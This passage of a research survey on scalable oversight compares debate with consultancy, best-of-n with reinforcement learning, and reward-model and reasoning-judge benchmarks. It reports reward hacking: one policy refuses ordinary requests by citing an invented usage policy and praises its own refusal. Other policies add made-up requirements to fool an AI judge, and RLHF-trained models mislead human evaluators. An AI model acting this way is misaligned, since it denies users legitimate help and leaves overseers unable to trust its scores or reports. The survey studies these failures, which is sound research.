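The step from single to ensembled consultancy shows the value of having a case for each answer, though averaging also cancels any general tendency of the judge to believe or doubt the speaker. Double consultancy adds direct comparison, since the judge can weigh one side's quotations against the other's. Debate adds replies and the effect of training against an opponent, which together account for only 2 of the 9 points between single consultancy and debate.

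The debaters' replies to each other seem to have contributed very little. Arnesen and colleagues trained another set of models to give only one speech each, without seeing the other debater's speech, and judges were as accurate with these debates as with two-turn ones. This fits the finding from prompted models that extra rounds add little, and goes further because these debates had no replies at all.

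One-speech debates also allow a cleaner test of the training itself, because the judge reads the same format as in double consultancy and any difference must come from how the models learned to argue. Accuracy was the same at the start of training. In the second half of training, every version of the debater led to more accurate verdicts than every version of the consultant, although the difference from the final consultant was not significant. Competition during training may therefore teach better habits even when the debaters never answer each other. A baseless claim may persuade a judge who has nothing to compare it with, but it should be less persuasive next to an opponent's quotation.

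### How the prompted result compares

As with prompted models, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, though the effect was modest. Debate's advantage over consultancy was much smaller than the 22 points Khan and colleagues measured with language-model judges. It was 9 points against the same kind of baseline and 2 points against the strongest one.

Training may not be the reason, because the judge had also changed. In the earlier study, the GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. If a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, a judge that agrees with it 90% of the time must accept at least 80% of the wrong answers, and so can't be right more than 60% of the time. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who worked on both the human debates and the 2024 training study, said that the earlier AI judge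 had been "way too exploitable by consultancy". The calibrated judge removed much of this disadvantage for consultancy. More persuasive consultants had made the earlier judge less accurate, but they made no clear difference to the calibrated judge's accuracy.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to the comparison itself. They argue that beating single consultancy shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. They propose measuring how much more a model earns by arguing for the truth:

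log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

Here *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer when the model argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer when the model argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29.

This measure is closer to what training would reward, and it doesn't depend on how often the experimenters assign each side. In a small prompted experiment on 100 school mathematics questions, debate still beat every alternative, while consultancy did worse than letting the judge decide alone. So the objection weakens the evidence that debate leads by a large margin, but debate still leads.

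### How hard the training pushed

DPO puts fairly mild pressure on a judge. Here the judge scored speeches from only two versions of the debater, whereas in online reinforcement learning it would keep scoring new outputs as the policy changed. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes more generally that DPO avoids one kind of reward hacking because no reward model scores the new outputs the policy explores during training, though DPO can still overfit its data. The fairly high *β* also kept the debater closer to its starting point.

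The 2023 experiments suggest that this matters, because they used online reinforcement learning on the same reading task and the debater found its "at first glance" trick while the judge was frozen. A good result after offline training also doesn't guarantee a good result after later online training. For reasoning models, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative offline training amplified reward hacking once online training followed. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues provided the first evidence that debate reduces reward hacking under online training, compared with a single policy and an AI judge.

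The judge also had an unusual advantage because it had learned from human verdicts on the same kind of question, and many of its training transcripts were ones the debater had learned to imitate. It wasn't trained on the DPO debater's speeches, so the 4-point gain doesn't simply reflect familiarity with them. But a developer working on a new task may not have human verdicts to train a judge on. Only about 10% of the human verdicts here were wrong. On a task where people are often wrong, the same procedure would teach the judge their mistakes.

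Finally, the researchers assigned each model the answer it had to defend. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argues that training should instead let a consultant choose its answer. If the best case for the right answer is usually more convincing than the best case for the wrong one, a consultant rewarded for winning should learn to pick the right answer. Roger put a 70% probability on trained open consultancy beating debate on QuALITY. Michael replied that debaters could also choose their answers, with the reward shaping that choice. His group had assigned answers so that a judge could not score well just by trusting the consultant.

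The 2024 results somewhat support Roger's argument. By the estimate above, the trained consultant won about 68% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 32% when arguing for the wrong one, so it would win more often by choosing the right answer whenever it could identify it. Consultancy might therefore have improved the policy's answers even though it did not improve judge accuracy. Michael acknowledged in his talk that the evidence so far showed more accurate supervisors, while the goal was to train more accurate models.

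## Reward models: best-of-n selection compared with reinforcement learning

Researchers can compare selection with training more directly for reward models than for debate, because they can use the same reward model for best-of-n selection and for reinforcement learning. If the two gave similar results, a developer could predict the effects of training by sampling outputs and ranking them. A benchmark takes even less work, since it tests a reward model once on a fixed set of labelled outputs.

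### Measuring true quality with a larger model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared best-of-n selection with reinforcement learning, and later studies build on that comparison. It tracked the true quality of outputs as optimization pushed the reward up. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, was used in their place. The gold model chose the better output in each pair it was shown, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict its choices from 90,000 of these pairs.

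Gao and colleagues then optimized a policy against one of these smaller models, called the proxy, using either best-of-n or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. They call the harm from optimizing too far "overoptimization".

### Where the two curves peak

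For each method, Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the gold score, measured as a gain over the starting policy. The curves depend on *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-n, the curve is

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

and for reinforcement learning it is

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*).

The coefficient *α* reflects how much optimization raises the gold score, and *β* reflects how strongly overoptimization reduces that gain. Both vary with the method and reward model.

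Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is *α* − 2*βd*, so the gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), where it equals *α*²/(4*β*). For reinforcement learning, the slope is *α* − *β* log *d* − *β*, so the gain peaks at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1), where it equals *β* times that distance.

The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak than the best-of-n curve. At twice the peak distance, best-of-n has lost its whole gain, while reinforcement learning still has about 61% of its gain. The reinforcement learning gain reaches zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

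Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it still fit when they checked it on values up to 60,000. The coefficient *β* fell smoothly as the proxy model got larger, which lets a developer extrapolate from small reward models to bigger ones. But they fitted the coefficients for reinforcement learning separately, so a developer can't use a best-of-n curve alone to predict where performance will peak during training.

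### Why equal KL is not equal pressure

It might seem possible to convert between the methods by comparing them at the same KL divergence. For best-of-n, there is an exact formula:

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The formula above can be derived by ranking all possible outputs by proxy score and giving each a position *u* between 0 and 1. An ordinary sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, but the best of *n* samples has probability density *n u*^(*n*−1), which is concentrated near the top. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the selected outputs, which gives the formula.

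| Outputs drawn | KL divergence, in nats | Distance *d* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

Going from 10 outputs to 1,000 only about doubles the distance. Reaching 50 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) would take about 10²² outputs. The prompted debate studies that used best-of-4 or best-of-16 as a stand-in for training therefore moved each speech only 0.6 or 1.8 nats from the model's usual behaviour.

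Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from the original model than best-of-n can, because its changes accumulate. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize.

KL divergence counts every change in the policy, including changes that affect neither score. A policy could change its wording a great deal without earning more reward, while a small, targeted change could substantially affect its behaviour. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods, although it works well within one method.

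The methods look more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, but reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-n, and it later peaked at a higher gold score. In this experiment, using best-of-n to predict the results of reinforcement learning would have overestimated the gold score early in training and underestimated its peak.

A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, so it didn't improve the gold score reached at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

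Later work has found a similar pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimization as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

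The amount of preference data also limits how much optimization can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the maximum gain grows roughly with the square root of either the allowed KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. By this rule, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit that the data places on the gain by only about 25%. They tested the rule with best-of-n and with a method that reweights outputs by proxy score, but not with reinforcement learning.

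### Why true quality falls

A proxy score can mislead simply because it is noisy. If it equals true quality plus independent random error, choosing the highest score favours lucky outputs as well as good ones. When quality and error are both normally distributed, the expected gain in quality is the gain in proxy score multiplied by

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. But that fraction is never negative, so this kind of noise can't make quality fall.

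Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

Selection alone can reach such outputs if *n* is large enough. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare selection to an auction, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They give conditions under which average true quality has at most one turning point as *n* increases, so once quality has peaked, drawing more outputs only lowers it. There can be more than one turning point if true quality rises, falls and rises again as the proxy score increases.

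In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also reports that a larger *n* favours candidates with overly optimistic scores. Picking at random, with better odds for higher-scoring candidates, helped only modestly.

Training adds to the problem because it changes the policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimization to this shift and shows that standard training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. It proposes refitting the reward model during training, with the existing comparisons reweighted to suit the current policy's outputs. With this correction, the policy kept improving without new data after standard PPO had stagnated.

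The curve for reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of how much a fresh reward model could help. If a developer splits a run into *k* equal stages, collects new feedback for each, and *α* and *β* stay the same, the final gold score rises by *βd* log *k*. Gao and colleagues expect this formula to fail when the stages become very short. They also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which the models they studied could not do.

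### Benchmark scores and training results

Developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts and tested how well its scores predict a reward model's performance in best-of-n selection and in reinforcement learning. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing would score 25%.

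For selection, they sampled 16 responses per prompt from the policy Tulu 3 8B SFT and had each of 113 reward models choose one. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with average performance on the selected responses. They then trained the same policy by PPO with 17 of the reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
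|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own model family | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three weak ones from the same family | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two from the policy's family, trained on different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. A very low benchmark score was a useful warning of poor results after PPO. But among the nine reward models in the first row, a gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark made almost no difference to the policies' scores after PPO. The reward model that scored 55.5 on the benchmark produced the best policy, which scored 60.7, while the one that scored 68.5 produced a policy that scored 59.8.

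The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best selection results, but they barely improved the policy in training. Across the 14 reward models that scored at least 49.8 on the benchmark, the correlation between best-of-16 and PPO results is about −0.5, so a developer who used best-of-n to choose among them would have tended to pick a worse one for training.

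Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. Their origins were fairly similar, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu models share a base model and differ only in their later training. The Llama-based reward models were good at best-of-16 selection from the initial policy, and the problem appeared only when PPO trained that same policy against them. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't remove it.

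There are two reasons to be cautious about the close results in the first row. Malik and colleagues tried various training settings and reported the best intermediate version of each policy, which makes the comparison fairer to each reward model but can hide a later fall in quality. The policies may also have reached a limit that had little to do with the reward model, since a policy trained by DPO on the same kind of preference data scored a similar 60.3.

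### Accuracy under selection and under PPO

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared selection and training under more controlled conditions. They trained ten reward models from the same starting model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They used each reward model as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs.

For each pair of proxy and gold reward models, the improvement in gold score from optimizing the proxy was divided by the improvement from optimizing the gold model. If optimizing the proxy raises the gold score by 1.5 points and optimizing the gold model raises it by 2, the ratio is 0.75. The rank correlation between the proxy's accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still give quite different results.

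Part of the difference comes from which outputs the reward model must tell apart. The most informative test pairs set a middling response against a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good response against a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimizes more aggressively, so the reward model must distinguish good outputs from even better ones. A benchmark full of obviously bad responses would do little to test that ability.

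The subject of the test also mattered less for PPO than for best-of-n. Accuracy on mathematics questions correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, but only at about 0.15 with PPO results. The researchers suggest that different types of prompt may influence one another during training.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported a more encouraging result. Scores on its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), had a correlation of 0.77 with how much people liked the trained policies. However, those policies were trained with DPO on responses sampled from the untrained policy. Nine reward models each scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the preferred one in the training pair, and the other came from a randomly chosen rank. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes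 comparing the resulting policies with one another and with untrained models.

This tests something close to best-of-16, because the policy learns to imitate the responses that the reward model would have selected. The reward model never scores outputs from the changed policy. Frick and colleagues caution that PPO may be more prone to overoptimization and may need different qualities in a reward model.

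The correlation of 0.77 is also uncertain because it rests on only nine policies. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, even before allowing for the many measures the researchers compared. The policies also had similar Arena ratings, ranging from 1172 to 1216, so the best would beat the worst in about 56% of votes. Four of the nine rated slightly below the untrained policy.

Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted human preference better than its average accuracy did. This finding may be more useful for training than the headline figure. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training, and an average can hide that weakness.

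### Reconciling the correlations

The three benchmark studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest.

| Study | Reward models | Method | Correlation with benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairs | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairs | PPO | 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO on the untrained policy's outputs | 0.77 |
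| Malik and colleagues | 9 from the policy's family | PPO | −0.3 (not significant) |

(The table uses ordinary linear correlations, so the PPO figure for Wen and colleagues differs slightly from the rank correlation above.)

The higher correlations mostly come from methods in which the reward model ranks outputs of an untrained policy, as it does in a benchmark. PPO is more demanding because the reward model has to keep giving useful scores as training changes the outputs.

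The results also depend on which reward models are compared. Wen and colleagues deliberately varied the quality of theirs by flipping labels, and accuracy reflected those differences even under PPO. In the *RewardBench 2* experiment, the nine reward models from the policy's family were all reasonably good, so there was less difference for the benchmark to detect. Wen and colleagues also built every reward model from the same model as the policy, so their experiment could not reveal the kind of mismatch that made the Llama-based reward models fail.

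Researchers can therefore use a benchmark or a best-of-n test to rule out a bad reward model with some confidence, but they have not been able to use either to reliably identify which of several good reward models is best for reinforcement learning.

### Accurate rewards that hardly vary

The Llama-based reward models left the policy close to where it started. This could mean that the policy learned the wrong things or barely learned at all. The second can happen even with a perfectly accurate reward model.

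Suppose a policy gives two answers, A and B, equally often, and A is better. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both are perfectly accurate and make the same choice in best-of-n selection. But in basic policy-gradient training, where the update size depends on the difference in reward, the first step towards A is 40 times larger with the second reward model.

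Razin and colleagues measure this spread as reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own outputs. They prove a lower bound on the training time needed for a given improvement. The bound is proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the bound is ten times higher.

They tested the idea by training a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model as the ground truth. Five proxy reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and other models' outputs. A sixth kept the ground truth's ranking of outputs but compressed the differences between scores. They put all the rewards on a common scale so that no reward model had an advantage merely because its scores were larger.

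The sixth reward model was perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five proxies. It improved the policy more slowly than less accurate proxies did. Even the ground truth reward, with a variance of 0.26, improved the policy more slowly than one of the proxies did for the first couple of passes through the training prompts.

After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true quality, while accuracy on the policy's own outputs had a correlation of −0.28. The negative correlation is partly because the experiment deliberately included an accurate reward model with low variance, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is generally harmful. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94, although this is again based on only a handful of reward models.

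High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but true quality didn't rise as much because the reward model was too inaccurate. Longer training also favoured more accurate reward models. With the proxies, true quality levelled off sooner than with the ground truth reward and sometimes fell.

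The proxies' accuracy also depended on which model produced the test outputs. The proxy trained only on other models' outputs was the most accurate of the five on such outputs, at 76%, but the least accurate on the policy's own, at 59%. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues, however, saw no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own outputs, perhaps because their reward models differed only in how many labels were wrong.

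GRPO rescales scores within each group, which should reduce the effect of a small spread. But the rescaling also magnifies tiny differences that may be noise, and Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold with GRPO.

A developer can measure accuracy and variance before training by sampling from the policy, but best-of-n captures only accuracy. Neither measure determines when reward hacking will begin. *SimHack* (2026) reports that runs from the same starting policy can develop very differently when only the learning rate, the order of the training tasks or the number of sampled outputs changes.

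## Reasoning judges: similar test scores, different training results

Many AI judges now write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and these reasoning judges tend to do better on benchmarks. Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, tested whether these judges also work better as a source of reward for training other models.

### Small judges that imitate a larger one

Like Gao and colleagues, they used a larger model as the measure of true quality. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with visible reasoning. It scored outputs from 0 to 9 on how well they followed a user's instruction. The researchers used about 164,000 of its judgments to train smaller judges, built from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

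The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning along with its score, a process called distillation. They then trained with GRPO, where a judge that predicted *ŝ* when the gold judge gave *s* earned a reward of

1 − (*ŝ* − *s*)²/81.

Predicting 7 instead of 9 would earn about 0.95. This second stage mostly improved formatting, cutting the share of malformed judgments from 5–10% to under 1%.

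The finished judges then supplied the reward for three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B). Each policy trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, which took about 120 hours. In these runs, the gold judge scored the policies' outputs on 1,000 held-out prompts but gave no rewards.

### What the agreement scores missed

Before training any policy, Liu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 test examples. On their scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Fine-tuning raised the 14B non-reasoning judge from 41.73 to 87.82. The fine-tuned reasoning judges scored 85.94 at 4B and 89.34 at 8B. A developer with only these figures might well choose a non-reasoning judge, because the 8B reasoning judge writes almost 1,000 tokens before each verdict.

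The two kinds of judge gave very different results in training. All the policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually showed severe reward hacking. Most of them reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell. With larger judges, the gold scores generally peaked higher and fell later. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of KL penalty with the 14B judge, and none prevented the hacking.

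Policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also got nearly the maximum reward, but their gold scores kept rising. With the smallest reasoning judge, at 1.7B, gold scores eventually fell, though less severely than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

Several variations on the judges show how little the agreement score revealed about training.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores in training |
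|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, high effort | 89.34 | Rose to a high level |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 85.99 | Better than low effort, but below high effort on average |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, high effort | 85.94 | Rose to a high level |
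| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.88 | More severe hacking than with medium effort |

Three of these judges had agreement scores of about 86, but training with them gave three different results. The judge with the highest agreement still led to reward hacking. It was a non-reasoning judge that also received a rubric for each instruction, written by the gold judge. Rubrics raised the 14B model's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90 before fine-tuning, but added only about two points after it.

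When Liu and colleagues skipped distillation and trained reasoning judges only by GRPO, policies hacked those judges much as they had hacked the non-reasoning ones. At 4B, skipping distillation lowered the judges' agreement by less than one point.

The amount of reasoning also mattered. The low-, medium- and high-effort judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens per judgment. Policies trained against the low-effort judge reached high rewards faster than those trained against the medium-effort judge, but had worse gold scores.

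Liu and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 8B judges that chose the better of two outputs. After fine-tuning, the non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge's choices 90.0% of the time, and the reasoning judge 94.8%. In training, each output's reward was its average win rate against the other outputs for the same prompt. Eight outputs make 28 pairs, so this took roughly six times as long as scoring each output once. Models trained against the non-reasoning judge again hacked it severely, while those trained against the reasoning judge again earned high scores from the gold judge.

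One likely reason the agreement test missed these differences is that none of its examples came from the policies being trained.

Static tests can still be informative when judges differ more widely. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school mathematics against frozen judges that could not see the correct answers. Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, hacking tended to be less severe when the judge's AUC was higher (rank correlation −0.69).

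With a policy of 0.5 billion parameters, for example, a judge with an AUC of 0.74 ended up accepting 99% of wrong answers, while one with an AUC of 0.885 accepted 47%. But two judges with almost identical AUCs, 0.844 and 0.842, accepted 86% and 76%. As with reward models, a static test is more reliable for identifying a poor judge than for choosing between similar ones.

### High scores for refusing the task

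Liu and colleagues inspected 100 examples of output from the Llama model trained against the 4B reasoning judge. The model consistently refused ordinary requests by citing a usage policy it had invented, then praised its own refusal. This behavior is not apparent from gold scores alone, which make reasoning judges appear to solve reward hacking.

The gold judge gave these refusals high scores. Its instructions already included a rule to treat outputs designed to win a high score as very poor, because earlier experiments had produced such outputs. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this particular trick, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

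The policies' gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests the policies had found an effective strategy by then. A shorter run might have shown only a modest, apparently healthy improvement.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark in which an AI judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's outputs with those of a baseline model. The 8B Llama policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash on the benchmark's 250 creative-writing prompts, which placed it between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored 39.1% against a stronger baseline, o3-mini, on 500 harder prompts that included software engineering and mathematics.

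The Llama policy trained with the pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the two sets with an adjustment for style, and 99.2% and 97.2% without it. It added made-up requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. The Qwen policies trained against the single-score reasoning judges did not match the Llama policy on Arena-Hard, so the starting model seems to affect how well such tricks transfer.

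These outputs suggest another explanation for the results of the distillation experiments. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge must learn from the gold judge's reasoning to be effective. But a judge that learns to reason like the gold judge may also learn its mistakes, so a trick that works on one would also work on the other. Without distillation, the small judge may have had different weaknesses, and the gold judge could still detect when a policy exploited them. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Distillation also can't fully explain why the trick works, since it worked on GPT-4.1 too, and the training judge wasn't distilled from GPT-4.1.

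### When the gold judge has the same flaws

The problem can be written as simple arithmetic. Let *Q* be the true quality of an output, and let each judge's score be *Q* plus that judge's error. The gap between the two scores is then

(*Q* + *e*(training)) − (*Q* + *e*(gold)) = *e*(training) − *e*(gold).

If a trick inflates the training judge's and the gold judge's scores by the same amount, both scores can rise without any improvement in true quality, and the gap between them doesn't change. Comparing the two judges can therefore reveal only the errors they don't share.

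A widening gap is still useful evidence. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8B policy on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GPT-4o-mini's score for the policy climbed to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either judge would shift its whole curve but could not make the two curves diverge. They add that this argument can't rule out the possibility that the gold judge's errors change as the policy changes. The errors of gpt-oss-120b did change in this way, but they made the policy look better.

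Choosing a gold judge from another company may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make mistakes on the same examples. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. For ten judges built from open-weight models, *ρ* was 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate on a set of 400 comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

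Similarly, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. It also found higher correlations between models from the same developer, whereas Hossain and colleagues found frontier judges about as correlated across providers as within one. Errors were much less correlated between frontier judges and small open-weight judges, at 0.07. So a weaker judge can add independent evidence, although it makes more mistakes.

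These correlations come from ordinary outputs, and training can make the problem worse by producing more of the errors that judges share. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) showed this on school mathematics, using an automatic check hidden from the judge to establish which answers were correct. A 4B model judged its own answers and trained on its verdicts using DPO. To leave plenty of room for error, Zhou had the model answer without showing its reasoning. The share of its own answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

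Zhou then showed the wrong answers to judges that had not been used in training. A Llama judge accepted 48% of them before training and 57% after, and a larger Qwen judge accepted 57% before and 77% after. Even a panel that required a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge to agree accepted 44% before and 55% after.

The judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to work the problem out again. Making the judge commit first works well when two answers either match or don't, but it would be harder to apply to an essay.

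A panel checked against people offers better evidence than a single gold judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each of which agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another. They measured the share of rubric items newly marked as satisfied by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with gpt-oss-120b.

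By this measure, the model that served as Liu and colleagues' gold judge worked well as a training judge. Here it checked specific rubric items, which may make it harder to mislead than when it gives a single overall score. Panel members given the rubric preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original model's on 78.4%, mainly because the trained policy's answers had become longer, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues also say they can't rule out failures shared by the panel and the training judges.

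### What the missing ground truth leaves open

Liu and colleagues had neither human ratings nor tasks with checkable answers, so their results can't show which judge trained the most useful policy. The Llama policy's final outputs were clearly bad, but its answers may have improved before the refusals took over. If so, a reasoning judge combined with early stopping could still be better than a non-reasoning judge. But the gold score may already have been misleading during the slow early rise. Human ratings of outputs from several points in each run would help settle this.

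Tasks with known answers also allow a comparison with RLVR, which rewards correct answers. In Wang's experiments, no pairing of policy and judge raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points. With RLVR, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, so the training method could improve it and the judges were at least partly responsible for the smaller gains. The 0.5B policy showed no clear gain even with RLVR, so its lack of progress is weak evidence about the judges. Liu and colleagues could not run this control on open-ended requests such as creative writing.

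## Human judges and models trained for their approval

People miss errors too, especially when they have only a few minutes to check an answer. A policy trained for human approval could learn to exploit people's mistakes, as other policies learned to exploit AI judges. To test this, researchers usually train the policy against a reward that imitates human verdicts, then ask people to judge outputs from before and after training.

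### More approval without more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment on two tasks. They are a different group from the Wen and colleagues who compared reward models under selection and PPO.

The first task was QuALITY, with two possible answers to each question. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy chose an answer and argued for it. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, a freelancing site, then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct, and they could read the passage. In the second task, a DeepSeek-Coder policy of the same size wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a programming benchmark. Ten university students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. The evaluators judged both versions of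 each policy on 250 questions per task. An output counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident that it was correct.

The policies were trained with PPO against three rewards. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on the human verdicts that Khan and colleagues collected, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, each problem had an average of 34 tests, and a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest. This reward imitated how students had checked programs in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

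Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but people approved more of them.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Human error rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human verdicts on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

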